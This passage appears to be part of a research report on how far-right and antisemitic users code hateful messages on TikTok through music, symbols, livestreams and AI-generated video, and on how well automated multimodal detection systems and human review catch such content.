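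Marloes Geboers and Marcus Bösch studied how far-right users in Germany spread messages through music. Their chapter, *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, covers the weeks around the elections of 1 September 2024 in Thuringia and Saxony. (It names Saxony-Anhalt by mistake.)

Geboers and Bösch first searched the app as someone interested in a recent knife attack might, and noticed two nationalist hashtags. Many posts under these hashtags used the same on-screen text, which challenged viewers to say what came after a song's intro. The researchers picked two of the songs and opened their sound pages, where TikTok lists the posts that use a particular sound. They could then collect posts in late August regardless of what the users had written.

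One of the songs has openly hateful lyrics about killing immigrants, set to an old folk tune. The other calls for killing people of Turkish descent, but users played only the intro, a techno beat without words. People who know the song can fill in the lyrics, but a program that transcribes speech would find no words. Some users hid the meaning in the image too, by pairing the intro with an ambiguous picture, such as an East German motorbike, a tractor or a pair of work shoes.

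Geboers and Bösch checked the posts again in early October and early December:

| Posts | Still online in October | Still online in December |
|---|---|---|
| Openly hateful song, all posts | 89% | 86% |
| Openly hateful song, posts that also had hateful text | 65% | 59% |
| Wordless intro with an ambiguous picture (65 posts) | 85% | 75% |
| Wordless intro with hateful text (38 posts) | 66% | 53% |

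They conclude that posts with the openly hateful song and posts with the covert one disappeared at comparable rates. The open lyrics did not make posts disappear faster, since by December 14% of the posts with that song were gone, compared with 25% of those that hid their meaning in both sound and picture.

Hateful text made more difference to whether a post disappeared. Among posts with the wordless intro, 47% of those with hateful text were no longer available, almost twice the share among those with only an ambiguous picture. The samples are small, but chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. TikTok may find it easier to check text than lyrics, or people who write slurs in their captions may also post worse things elsewhere and lose their whole accounts.

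Posts with a song about killing immigrants disappeared no faster than the Saxony election posts that Ruiz and colleagues tracked, 17.4% of which were gone after three months. The comparison is rough because some posts on the sound page may have been months old when Geboers and Bösch collected them. Those posts would already have survived the first day, when TikTok makes most of its removals. Geboers and Bösch also could not tell whether TikTok or the user had taken a post down.

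Few people saw these posts. Those with the openly hateful song averaged 1,457 plays and those with the intro 1,821. Geboers and Bösch suspect TikTok kept them out of the For You feed, which would also mean few users came across and reported them. But people could still find them by accident. When the researchers searched from a new account for the harmless version of the intro challenge, the ninth result used the racist song.

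Removing one copy of a sound also leaves the others, because users can upload the same song under another name and each upload gets its own page. Geboers and Bösch found a version of a well-known dance hit, mixed with a line expressing admiration for Hitler, that users had copied into 1,036 posts.

### The same song or symbol elsewhere

Most people play that dance hit, Gigi D'Agostino's "L'Amour Toujours", because they like it. In May 2024 a group of young Germans chanted a xenophobic slogan to its melody on the island of Sylt, and news coverage spread the song's association with the slogan further. Banning the song from TikTok would remove far more party videos than propaganda.

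*Malicious earworms and useful memes* describes a study of motorbike posts that used a far-right sound. In a sample of 36 accounts, three were clearly fascist and the other 33 weren't clearly right-wing. Most of the owners of those 33 accounts had probably copied the tune from other motorbike videos without knowing where it came from. Opponents of the far right also use such sounds. One anti-fascist account with 21,900 followers used a fascist song to reach fascists and argue with them.

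Names cause the same difficulty. Allen (2024), in *Beyond Hitler and Mussolini*, found admiring posts about Oswald Mosley, but searching for his name also returned clips of the actor who plays him in the TV drama *Peaky Blinders*. Allen noticed that TikTok seemed to treat names differently depending on how often people use them innocently. A search for Léon Degrelle, an obscure Belgian fascist, returned no videos, while a search for Hitler now returned results under a warning banner. This is a sensible compromise, but it relies on moderators knowing which obscure names matter.

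Coded trends can also spread through people who don't understand them. In April 2023 TikTok users began pretending to hunt for gnomes. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, explained that the gnomes stood for Jews and that users who didn't know this helped the trend grow. It found gnome-hunting videos with more than 1.7 million views. A coder who correctly records an antisemitic reference in such a video therefore can't assume that its maker is antisemitic.

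What a post means and what its maker intended are separate questions. In February 2026 a local politician from Germany's AfD shared an Instagram video that combined a nickname for Hitler, an emoji that antisemites use for Jews and the myth that elites drink children's blood. VOX-Pol reports that she said she had not recognised any of the references. The original maker is unlikely to have put all three in one short text by accident, but their presence doesn't prove what she knew when she shared the video.

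Evidence of intent usually has to come from outside the post. The Blue Square Alliance, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, describes investigations of university-linked "Agarthan Society" accounts. In private chats, participants called the content satire while sharing extremist material. Such chats are better evidence of intent than a meme, although people may be joking or pretending to joke there too.

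Researchers would also have to ask viewers what they understood, for example by showing half of them the Agartha post with the number and the other half the same post without it. If most people in both groups gave the same answer, the denial would be reaching only those who already knew the code. Researchers can't learn this from comments, because people who missed the reference have little reason to write about it.

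### Far-right livestreams

In a livestream, the parts of a message may come from different people and be minutes apart. For *Live-Streaming*, a study of the German far right, van Boheemen, Bösch and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of 314 TikTok accounts by searching for hashtags, emojis and other symbols common among far-right users. On the evening of 2 July 2025, they monitored these accounts with a program they had built and recorded 107 livestream fragments. They transcribed the speech, saved the comments and looked through the recordings for propaganda.

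Much of the talk in the streams was about the weather, breakfast or sunscreen. One streamer kept turning such conversations towards people's origins, then to racial theories and "history lessons" about Nazi Germany. Others told a story about baking that stood for the murder of six million Jews, and viewers' comments made the meaning clear. A transcript of the speech alone would read as a strange story about a baker, and the comments alone as fragments.

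Clothes and gestures added to the message. One streamer wore a branded T-shirt under a partly open jacket that left only the letters "NS", for National Socialism, visible. Another performed the dab, stretching out one arm and bending the other across the face, which at a football match would be an ordinary celebration. Because this streamer was wearing neo-Nazi clothing and playing a Nazi pop song, the outstretched arm resembled a Nazi salute, though Van Boheemen and colleagues call the example ambiguous.

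An automated tool rated only 26 of 5,609 comments as highly toxic. The researchers attribute this to coded language, which the tool was not designed to recognise. Given what they heard, that must be part of the explanation, but many of the comments really were about the weather. The researchers reviewed the recordings unsystematically and did not code every comment by hand, so they cannot say how many hateful comments the tool missed.

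Livestreaming also brings in money. Viewers can buy virtual gifts and send them to streamers, which van Boheemen and colleagues saw in 39 clips. The highest-earning stream made €114, and they estimate that TikTok keeps half of what viewers spend on gifts. The sums are small, but they give streamers a reason to provoke. After one contest between streamers for gifts, viewers posted xenophobic insults and the address of a streamer's shop, and urged others to storm it.

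The team also examined 778 decisions about livestreams that TikTok had reported to the EU's public database, sampled on the same day. Of these, 713 concerned TikTok's shopping rules, 38 concerned violent content and none was listed under hate speech. Van Boheemen and colleagues conclude that TikTok acts most consistently when its commercial interests are at stake. The figures give some reason to suspect this, but they cover a single day and nobody knows how many streams broke each rule, so they cannot show which rules TikTok enforces best.

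### AI-made videos

Many Agartha videos use AI-generated pictures of underground cities and elf-like inhabitants. Before image and video generators were widely available, someone would have had to draw or film these scenes. In *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (May 2026), CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, examines how people use such tools on five platforms.

CyberWell's analysts found posts with keywords and AI detection tools, then judged them by the IHRA definition of antisemitism and two categories of their own. They confirmed 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026. About 110 of these (35.8%) were on TikTok. This percentage covers only the posts CyberWell found, so it doesn't measure TikTok's share of all AI-generated antisemitism.

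All but about five of the posts dated from June 2025 or later, which CyberWell describes as a sharp turning point. Better video generators probably contributed, but so did the war between Israel and Iran that June, when an AI-generated song celebrating attacks on Tel Aviv spread across the major platforms. The song came from a single creator and makes up a significant share of the sample, which shows how one popular song can make a whole category of content appear to surge.

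TikTok had removed 88.2% of its posts, compared with 67% for Meta's platforms, 28.1% for YouTube and 20% for X. However, CyberWell had asked the platforms to remove the song, and TikTok, Meta and YouTube all treat its reports as trusted, so TikTok's high rate may partly reflect how well it responds to a specialist organisation. Most of the posts that stayed online were less explicit and relied on stereotypes, jokes or labels such as "satire".

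Posts that glorified, justified or called for violence made up 33.2% of the sample and received 33.7% of the views, but 41.4% of the likes, shares and comments. They therefore drew more reactions per view than the sample as a whole, with about the same number of views per post. In a press release, CyberWell (2026) took the higher engagement to mean that the most extreme material had reached the widest audiences, but the view counts in the report contradict this.

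One meme illustrates how AI generators make it easier to turn written hate into video. It began as a joke in comment sections that mocked the Jewish connection to the land of Israel by claiming that all sorts of things had been "promised" to Jews 3,000 years ago. In July 2025, users began turning it into videos with Veo 3, Google's video generator. It then returned to comment sections, where people used it to mock victims of antisemitic attacks, according to CyberWell. Users no longer need actors, a camera or drawing skills to make such videos, and they can make another version as soon as TikTok removes the first.

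People can also use AI to invent the speaker. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Rabbis Spread Antisemitism on TikTok* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a network of at least 49 TikTok accounts with AI-generated rabbis who repeated antisemitic stereotypes and conspiracy theories. The Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, uncovered the network, according to JNS's *Report exposes network of fake AI ‘rabbis’ promoting antisemitism on TikTok* (2026). A stereotype about Jews can sound like an admission when a rabbi appears to be saying it, so the picture changes how viewers take the words. The accounts had more than 950,000 followers in total, counting people once for each account they followed.

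Such videos may become harder for researchers to count as the tools improve. CyberWell's analysts recognised AI-generated posts by platform labels, watermarks, visible signs of artificial images and remarks by the people who shared them. A realistic video with none of these could pass as ordinary footage. If a future study finds fewer AI-generated posts, that may only mean analysts recognised fewer of them.

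## Automated detection of hateful video at scale

TikTok users make 269 million posts a day, and a person taking 20 seconds to judge each one would need about 1.5 million hours. TikTok therefore uses programs to sort posts and sends only a small share to people. In published tests, the best programs recognise most openly hateful videos but do much worse when the hate depends on how picture, sound and text fit together. The test collections also contain a far higher proportion of hateful videos than TikTok probably does.

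### From a video file to a decision

A detection system usually starts by comparing a new upload with files that moderators have already banned. It computes a short code, called a fingerprint, from the picture or sound, and this code stays nearly the same if somebody crops or compresses the file. The method takes little computing power and works well for copies of known footage, but it can't recognise a video that nobody has banned yet.

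For new material, the program has to analyse the content. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CLARA*, describe a research system that goes through the usual steps:

1. Speech recognition turns what people say into text, and text recognition reads any words visible in 40 still frames.
2. Encoders turn the words, frames and sound into lists of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists.
3. Fusion combines the lists, so that the program can consider what someone says together with what the picture shows.
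4. A classifier turns the result into a score.

The platform then chooses score thresholds. It may automatically remove videos with very high scores, send those with intermediate scores to human reviewers and leave the rest alone.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, a paper from TikTok, explain how a language model can produce such a score. The model answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether a video breaks a rule. Before it answers, it gives each word a raw value, here y for "yes" and n for "no", and the system converts these into a number between 0 and 1:

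score = eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ)

If y is 2 and n is 0, the score is 0.88. The system would flag the video at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

A coded or split message can get lost at any of these steps:

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Matching known files | Somebody has made a new version |
| Turning speech and on-screen text into words | The sound has no words, or the text appears between two sampled frames |
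| Encoding | The program recognises an object or number but not what it refers to |
| Fusion | The program doesn't connect the parts, or a long harmless stretch drowns out a short hateful one |
| Score and threshold | Weak evidence from several channels produces a score just below the threshold |
| Human review | The reviewer doesn't know the reference |

Text recognition will correctly read the number in an Agartha meme, but a program can't recognize the number as hateful unless it connects it with the myth. Programs that sample frames can also miss symbols that appear briefly. If a program takes eight evenly spaced frames from a 30-second video, the frames are nearly four seconds apart, and a symbol shown for a third of a second has only about a 9% chance of appearing in one of them.

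Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the loss during fusion. Their program splits a video into clips at the ends of sentences, analyses each clip, and looks for connections between clips. When they replaced the last step with a simple average of the clips, performance fell on every dataset, and on Chinese videos the program became little better than one that labels every video harmless.

### What the programs learn from

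Researchers need posts labelled by people to train and test detection programs. Fillies, Theisen and colleagues collected 10,586 German TikTok comments for *A novel German TikTok hate speech dataset* and had three trained annotators label them for hate speech and far-right extremism. The annotators judged 13.76% of the comments (about 1,457) to be hateful. Much of the hate was aimed at politicians, especially Greens, and at women and immigrants.

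The team developed its 32 labels with experts on online extremism. Such detailed labels let researchers test whether a program that recognises insults against politicians also recognises hostility to immigrants. But the dataset has fewer than 1,500 hateful comments, so the rarer labels probably have too few examples for a program to learn from. The 13.76% figure applies only to the comment sections the team chose.

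Labelling videos takes longer, and the main collections are small:

| Dataset | Videos | Source | Share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateMM | 1,083 | BitChute | 40% |
| MultiHateClip | about 2,000 | YouTube (English) and Bilibili (Chinese) | 33%, including offensive videos |
| DeHate | 6,688 | BitChute and TikTok | 32% |
| ImpliHateVid | 2,009 | BitChute and Odysee | 50% |
| DeepHarm-7K | 7,110 | six platforms, not including TikTok | 7% discriminatory, 45% harmful in any way |

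BitChute, a video site with little moderation, hosts a lot of hateful material that larger platforms have banned, as Rehman, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) note in *ImpliHateVid*. People who post there have little reason to speak in code. *HateMM* (2023) found that speech in its hateful videos scored higher for swearing, aggression and violence than speech in the others. Its videos average about two and a half minutes, so they contain more speech to analyse than a short TikTok clip set to music. A program can therefore do well on HateMM by recognising open abuse and still miss much of what people post on TikTok.

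*Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the datasets HateMM and MultiHateClip as small and drawn from narrow sources. It reports that one team got better results by adding labelled memes to its training videos, since memes and short videos often combine words and pictures in similar ways.

### One channel or several

Most of these studies report an F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

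F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for hateful videos and the F1 for harmless ones. A program that calls every video harmless has an F1 of 0 for the hateful ones, but because most of the videos are harmless, it still gets a macro-F1 of about 0.4 on these datasets. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 programs on the same videos, including these five:

| Program | HateMM | MultiHateClip, English | MultiHateClip, Chinese | DeHate |
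|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (BERT) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Sound only (Wav2Vec) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Pictures only (ViViT) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| General model with instructions (Qwen3-VL) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All channels (CLARA) | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

CLARA did best on all four. On HateMM, its macro-F1 fell to between 0.71 and 0.74 when Zhang and colleagues removed any one of text, sound or pictures. But combining channels explains only part of its lead. An older program that simply joined the three lists of numbers reached 0.77 on HateMM, so more of the improvement over single channels came from CLARA's better design.

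DeHate is the only one of these datasets with TikTok videos, and CLARA did worst on it. CLARA classified 73.5% of the videos correctly, but labeling every video harmless would have been right 68.3% of the time. DeHate also includes BitChute videos, so it is hard to know how much of the difficulty comes from TikTok.

Rehman and colleagues report that their program correctly classified 97.6% of HateMM videos in a single test set of 210. A year later, CLARA averaged 87.9% over five splits of the data. Until another team reproduces the 97.6%, it is safer to treat a figure under 90% as the state of the art on HateMM.

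### Explicit and implicit hate

Rehman and colleagues built their dataset to compare explicit hate, such as slurs, with implicit hate, which relies on hints, coded language or context. In a test on 106 videos with implicit hate, their program labelled 23% correctly when it used only text and 67% when it used text, sound and pictures. This looks like strong evidence that detecting implicit hate requires all three.

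The full results are less clear. The program had to choose between three labels, and the published precision and recall figures imply these totals:

| | Text only | All channels |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit videos labelled implicit | 24 of 106 | 71 of 106 |
| Explicit videos labelled explicit | 70 of 94 | 46 of 94 |
| Hateful videos labelled harmless | 45 of 200 | 45 of 200 |
| Harmless videos labelled hateful | 22 of 201 | 21 of 201 |

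The two versions missed the same number of hateful videos. Adding sound and pictures mainly changed which kind of hate the program assigned to a video. The combined version was therefore no better in this test for a moderator who wants to catch both kinds, although Rehman and colleagues report that it did better in a separate test with only two labels.

*Beyond the Explicit* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that sound matters. Its DeepHarm-VL program supplements the transcript with descriptions of background noises and the speaker's tone, which can show whether a sentence is sincere or sneering. Without those descriptions, the program's F1 score for discriminatory videos fell from 0.81 to 0.66, even though it still had the words and pictures.

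DeepHarm-VL correctly classified 91% of videos as harmful or harmless, but it recognised only 42% of those in the dataset's category for implicit harm. That category covers videos that promote "harmful, distorted, or inappropriate social values" rather than implicit hate. An example is a video that makes abandoning a pregnant partner seem normal. Li and colleagues based their categories partly on official guidelines, including Chinese rules for reviewing short videos, so researchers elsewhere might not consider some of these videos harmful.

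### Messages split between harmless parts

In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied videos in which every part is harmless alone but at least two parts together convey something harmful. The message may be split between successive scenes or between picture and sound. They collected 178 such videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, along with 122 harmless ones on similar topics, and made several thousand more with AI.

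In a sample of the real videos, viewers who watched a harmful video in full judged it harmful 94% of the time. Other viewers, who saw only the separate parts in shuffled order, judged them harmful 6% of the time.

The AI models missed most of the real harmful videos. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 33% of the videos whose harmful content was split between scenes and 18% of those where it was split between picture and sound. When the researchers gave it a list defining the forbidden categories, these shares rose to 35% and 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 detected only 19% of the first kind, even with the list. The models rarely flagged harmless videos, so they could probably have flagged more videos without overwhelming reviewers.

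Giving three models 64 frames instead of 8 changed the result by at most 1.7 percentage points, and sharper images didn't help either. The models had apparently detected the separate parts of the videos but failed to connect them.

These percentages somewhat understate how well the models could flag videos for moderation, because a detection counted only if another AI model judged the explanation correct. A moderation system can send a video to a reviewer for the wrong reason and still catch it. The test also covered eight kinds of harm, including violence and misinformation. Among the AI-made videos about discrimination, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the list detected 31% of those split between scenes and 43% of those split between picture and sound.

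Training improved detection much more than better instructions did. Training models on AI-made examples, with explanations of how the parts combined, raised detection by more than 60 points for the strongest models. Detection also rose sharply on the real videos, with no loss of accuracy on harmless ones. A company that collects or makes suitable examples can therefore correct much of this weakness, at least for the kinds of combination it has thought of.

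### New platforms and languages

A program that works on one platform may fail on another, where people use different slang, music and symbols. When Li and colleagues tested DeepHarm-VL on HateMM without adapting it, the program classified 85% of the videos correctly, close to CLARA's 88%. This is encouraging, although the open abuse in HateMM's BitChute videos may be relatively easy to recognise, even for a program developed for another platform.

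General models did much worse when the language changed. Yang, Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Training-Free and Interpretable Hateful Video Detection via Multi-stage Adversarial Reasoning*, asked several models whether videos were hateful, without training them for the task:

| Model and dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, HateMM | 56% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HateMM | 52% | 98% |
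| GPT-5-mini, MultiHateClip (Chinese) | 55% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MultiHateClip (Chinese) | 51% | 61% |

On HateMM, both models caught nearly all the hateful videos, but GPT-5-mini also flagged about half of the harmless ones. Its precision reached 56% only because 40% of the videos in the dataset are hateful. On TikTok, where hateful videos are much rarer, nearly all of its flags would be false.

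Yang and colleagues then had the models describe each video neutrally, argue that it was hateful, argue that it wasn't, and finally decide. On HateMM, this cut the share of harmless videos that GPT-5-mini flagged from about 51% to 39%, while recall fell by only one point. On the Chinese videos, recall fell from 45% to 27%. The instructions were in English for both datasets, which may have contributed to this drop. But the datasets differ in more than language, because the Chinese one also counts merely offensive videos as hateful.

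For many languages, there isn't enough labelled material even to measure performance properly. *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of videos in Mexican Spanish, has 278 clips in its test set. Only 39 contain hate speech, and six of those are racist or xenophobic. Each of the six that a program misses lowers its recall for that category by 17 percentage points.

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, two native speakers each from Italy, France and Sweden labelled 300 TikTok videos, 100 per country. The best model's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was moderate for Italy but only fair for France and Sweden. The higher Italian score may not mean that the model understood Italian videos better, since kappa tends to be lower when one category is rare. About half of the Italian sample was harmful, compared with about a fifth of the French one.

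### What TikTok and Kuaishou have built

Running a large model on every upload would be expensive. In the audit, roughly 10,500 verdicts cost about $50. Half were based on still frames and half on full videos, which cost about twice as much, so each set of frames cost about a third of a cent. At that price, checking frames from 269 million posts a day would cost more than $300 million a year. TikTok can run its own models more cheaply than an outside customer can rent one, but it still has good reason to limit their use.

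*Filter-And-Refine* describes TikTok's system for detecting violations at scale. A small, fast program called a router first compares each new video with "seed videos" that represent known kinds of violation. It excludes about 97.5% of videos from further review because they don't resemble any seed video closely enough, and a language model scores the rest. If the system handled all 269 million daily posts, the language model would receive about 6.7 million. According to the paper, this approach takes 1.5% of the computing power needed to run the model on every video.

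The language model's best F1 was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for an older kind of classifier. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system took 41% more automatic actions on average, and its precision improved by 19%. The extra actions could have replaced human decisions or caught violations that nobody would have reviewed. In either case, programs now make more of TikTok's moderation decisions. The results are averages across the 12 kinds, and hate may be harder to detect than most.

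The F1 of 0.61 also leaves out the router's mistakes, because the 50,000 test videos came from those that the router had let through. The language model can't catch a hateful video it never receives, so the recall of the whole system is

system recall = router recall × language model recall

If the router passes on 80% of hateful videos and the language model catches 80% of those, the system catches 64% overall. Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the router can miss violations but don't estimate how many. It is especially likely to miss a new coded trend, which may not resemble any seed video. But moderators who notice the trend can add an example to the seed collection without retraining anything.

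In a later TikTok paper, *Reasoning-Enhanced Domain-Adaptive Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) aim to replace the many small classifiers that platforms train for separate problems. They trained one model to describe short videos, answer questions about the moderation rules and reason step by step about possible violations. They report that this significantly improved detection, including for problems the model was not specifically trained on. Such a model could help detect hate because a platform could explain a new rule or symbol in words before it had thousands of labelled examples.

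Kuaishou, a Chinese competitor of TikTok, says in *VLM as Policy* (2025) that the rate at which users reported videos fell by 20% after it introduced a language model for moderation. This suggests that users saw fewer videos they objected to. Report rates are a poor measure of coded hate, however, because users who don't understand a reference, or who enjoy it, won't report it.

### A day in the review queue

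Platforms also have to decide how many videos to send to people. The work required is easy to calculate:

hours = posts × share flagged × seconds per video / 3,600

To see what a platform loses by flagging fewer posts, suppose again that one in 10,000 posts is hateful and that a program flags 1% of all posts, including 80% of the hateful ones. The platform then raises the threshold until the program flags only 0.1% of all posts.

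How much recall this costs depends on how the scores are distributed. A simple assumption is that the scores of harmless and hateful posts form two bell curves of the same width, with the hateful curve further to the right. In that case

recall = Φ(d − t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, d is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and t is how far the threshold lies above the centre of the harmless curve, both in standard deviations. Flagging 1% of posts puts t at about 2.33, and a recall of 80% then means that d is about 3.17. Flagging 0.1% moves t to about 3.09, and recall falls to 53%.

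| | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Videos sent to people each day | 2,690,000 | 269,000 |
| Hours of review at 20 seconds each | 14,944 | 1,494 |
| Reviewers employed | about 3,500 | about 350 |
| Hateful posts in the queue | about 21,500 | about 14,200 |
| Hateful posts missed | about 5,400 | about 12,700 |
| Share of the queue that is hateful | 0.8% | 5.3% |

The number of reviewers is based on six hours of viewing a day, five days a week. Raising the threshold saves nine tenths of the work but more than doubles the number of hateful posts that stay up. The larger queue takes 13,450 extra hours to review and catches about 7,300 more hateful posts, which is nearly two hours per post. A platform might reasonably use that time for something else, such as reviewing videos that are spreading quickly.

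Twenty seconds is also optimistic for coded material, because a reviewer may have to replay the video, read the comments and look up a number or song. If each video took two minutes, the smaller queue would need about 2,100 reviewers.

Moderators who check flagged videos need to know the language. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* cites TikTok's EU transparency reports, which show an average of about 620 moderators for French, 396 for Italian and 98 for Swedish in 2023 and 2024. If each spent just over four hours a day reviewing, at 20 seconds a video, the 98 Swedish moderators could check about 75,000 videos a day for violations of any of TikTok's rules, not only those on hate. A flagging threshold that gives the French team a manageable number of videos might therefore give the Swedish team far more than it can handle.

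### Who gets flagged by mistake

People who oppose hate often reproduce hateful material. A teacher may show Nazi propaganda, a journalist may broadcast part of an attacker's video, and someone who has received abuse may read it aloud. TikTok's rules allow such educational and critical uses, but a program that looks for a banned clip or slur can't distinguish them from the original. Matching known files is the least discriminating step, because a news report that includes ten seconds of a terrorist's video contains the same footage as the terrorist's upload.

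*Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) describes 5,000 tweets with both text and images, collected using terms such as "maga" and "muslim". Annotators labelled 37.0% as hateful, 2.3% as counter-speech and 7.3% as reclaimed, meaning that people used hostile language about their own group in a non-hateful way. In 61% of cases, annotators needed both the text and the image to decide.

A program that flagged every tweet in the first three groups and nothing else would catch all the hate with a precision of 79%, which most of the video programs above would be unlikely to match. But about one flag in five, 480 in total, would be a mistake affecting someone who was objecting to hate or reclaiming hostile language. Nearly 370 of these mistakes would affect people reclaiming it, many of them members of the minorities the rules are supposed to protect.

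Overall accuracy hides the harm of wrongly flagging counter-speech, because a program that flagged every piece of it in the dataset would lose only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. The standard test set has only about a dozen tweets of counter-speech, too few to measure the problem well. Most of the video datasets have just two labels, hateful or not, so researchers who use them can't report separately how a program treats history lessons, news or counter-speech.

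On some topics, people who object to hate may outnumber those who post it, as one of Jikeli and colleagues' two coders found for tweets about Jews. Words with more than one use also put minority users at risk of being flagged. For example, some Romani people in Hungary use a contested name for themselves, and a program that treats it as a slur will flag their ordinary videos.

In the second quarter of 2026, the number of videos TikTok restored after appeals was about 3% of the number it removed. The share of wrongful removals could be higher, since some people don't know how to appeal or don't bother. The figure also doesn't show how often TikTok wrongly removes videos as hateful, or whose videos those are.

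Yang and colleagues argue that wrongly flagging a harmless video is worse than missing a hateful one, and they designed their system accordingly. This is reasonable for automatic removal but makes less sense for choosing videos for human review, where a false flag takes 20 seconds of a reviewer's time and the video can stay up in the meantime. Platforms can use a high threshold for removal and a lower one for review.

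### How far to rely on newer models

One argument for relying on language models is that they have improved quickly at tasks older programs couldn't do. A keyword filter can't tell a history lesson from a tribute, while a language model can process the speaker's tone, the picture and a written rule together. It can also generate an explanation of its decision, which helps a reviewer check it and a user challenge it. Most of the models in these studies are no longer their makers' best, and Google and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. The large gains from training on split messages also suggest that low scores in 2026 partly reflect what companies had trained their models to do, rather than a fixed limit.

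People disagree about what counts as hateful, and better models won't change that. Ruiz and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which political posts were intolerant, and the three Italian speakers who labelled videos for *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* reached a kappa of only 0.45. A model that perfectly reproduced one annotator's judgements would still get a mediocre score when tested against another's. A platform can settle some of these cases by writing clearer rules, but the model would then be applying the platform's choice on a question about which people still disagree.

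Commercial models sometimes refuse to answer, which is another difficulty for outside researchers who use them. In the audit of France, Italy and Sweden, Gemini's safety filters blocked about 1.1% of the videos. Most of the blocked videos that the researchers could categorize came from searches about nudity and sex. If a filter also blocked the most extreme hateful videos, a study of hateful content would undercount them.

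People who post hate adapt to moderation, and they can use new models too. A company can train its system to recognise this year's combinations of song, symbol and joke, but a fixed test set won't show how well it detects next year's. To measure that, researchers would have to keep collecting new random samples and have people who know the current references check both the videos the system flags and some of those it passes. Someone would also have to notice a new reference before adding it to the rules, and so far that has often been a person reading the comments.
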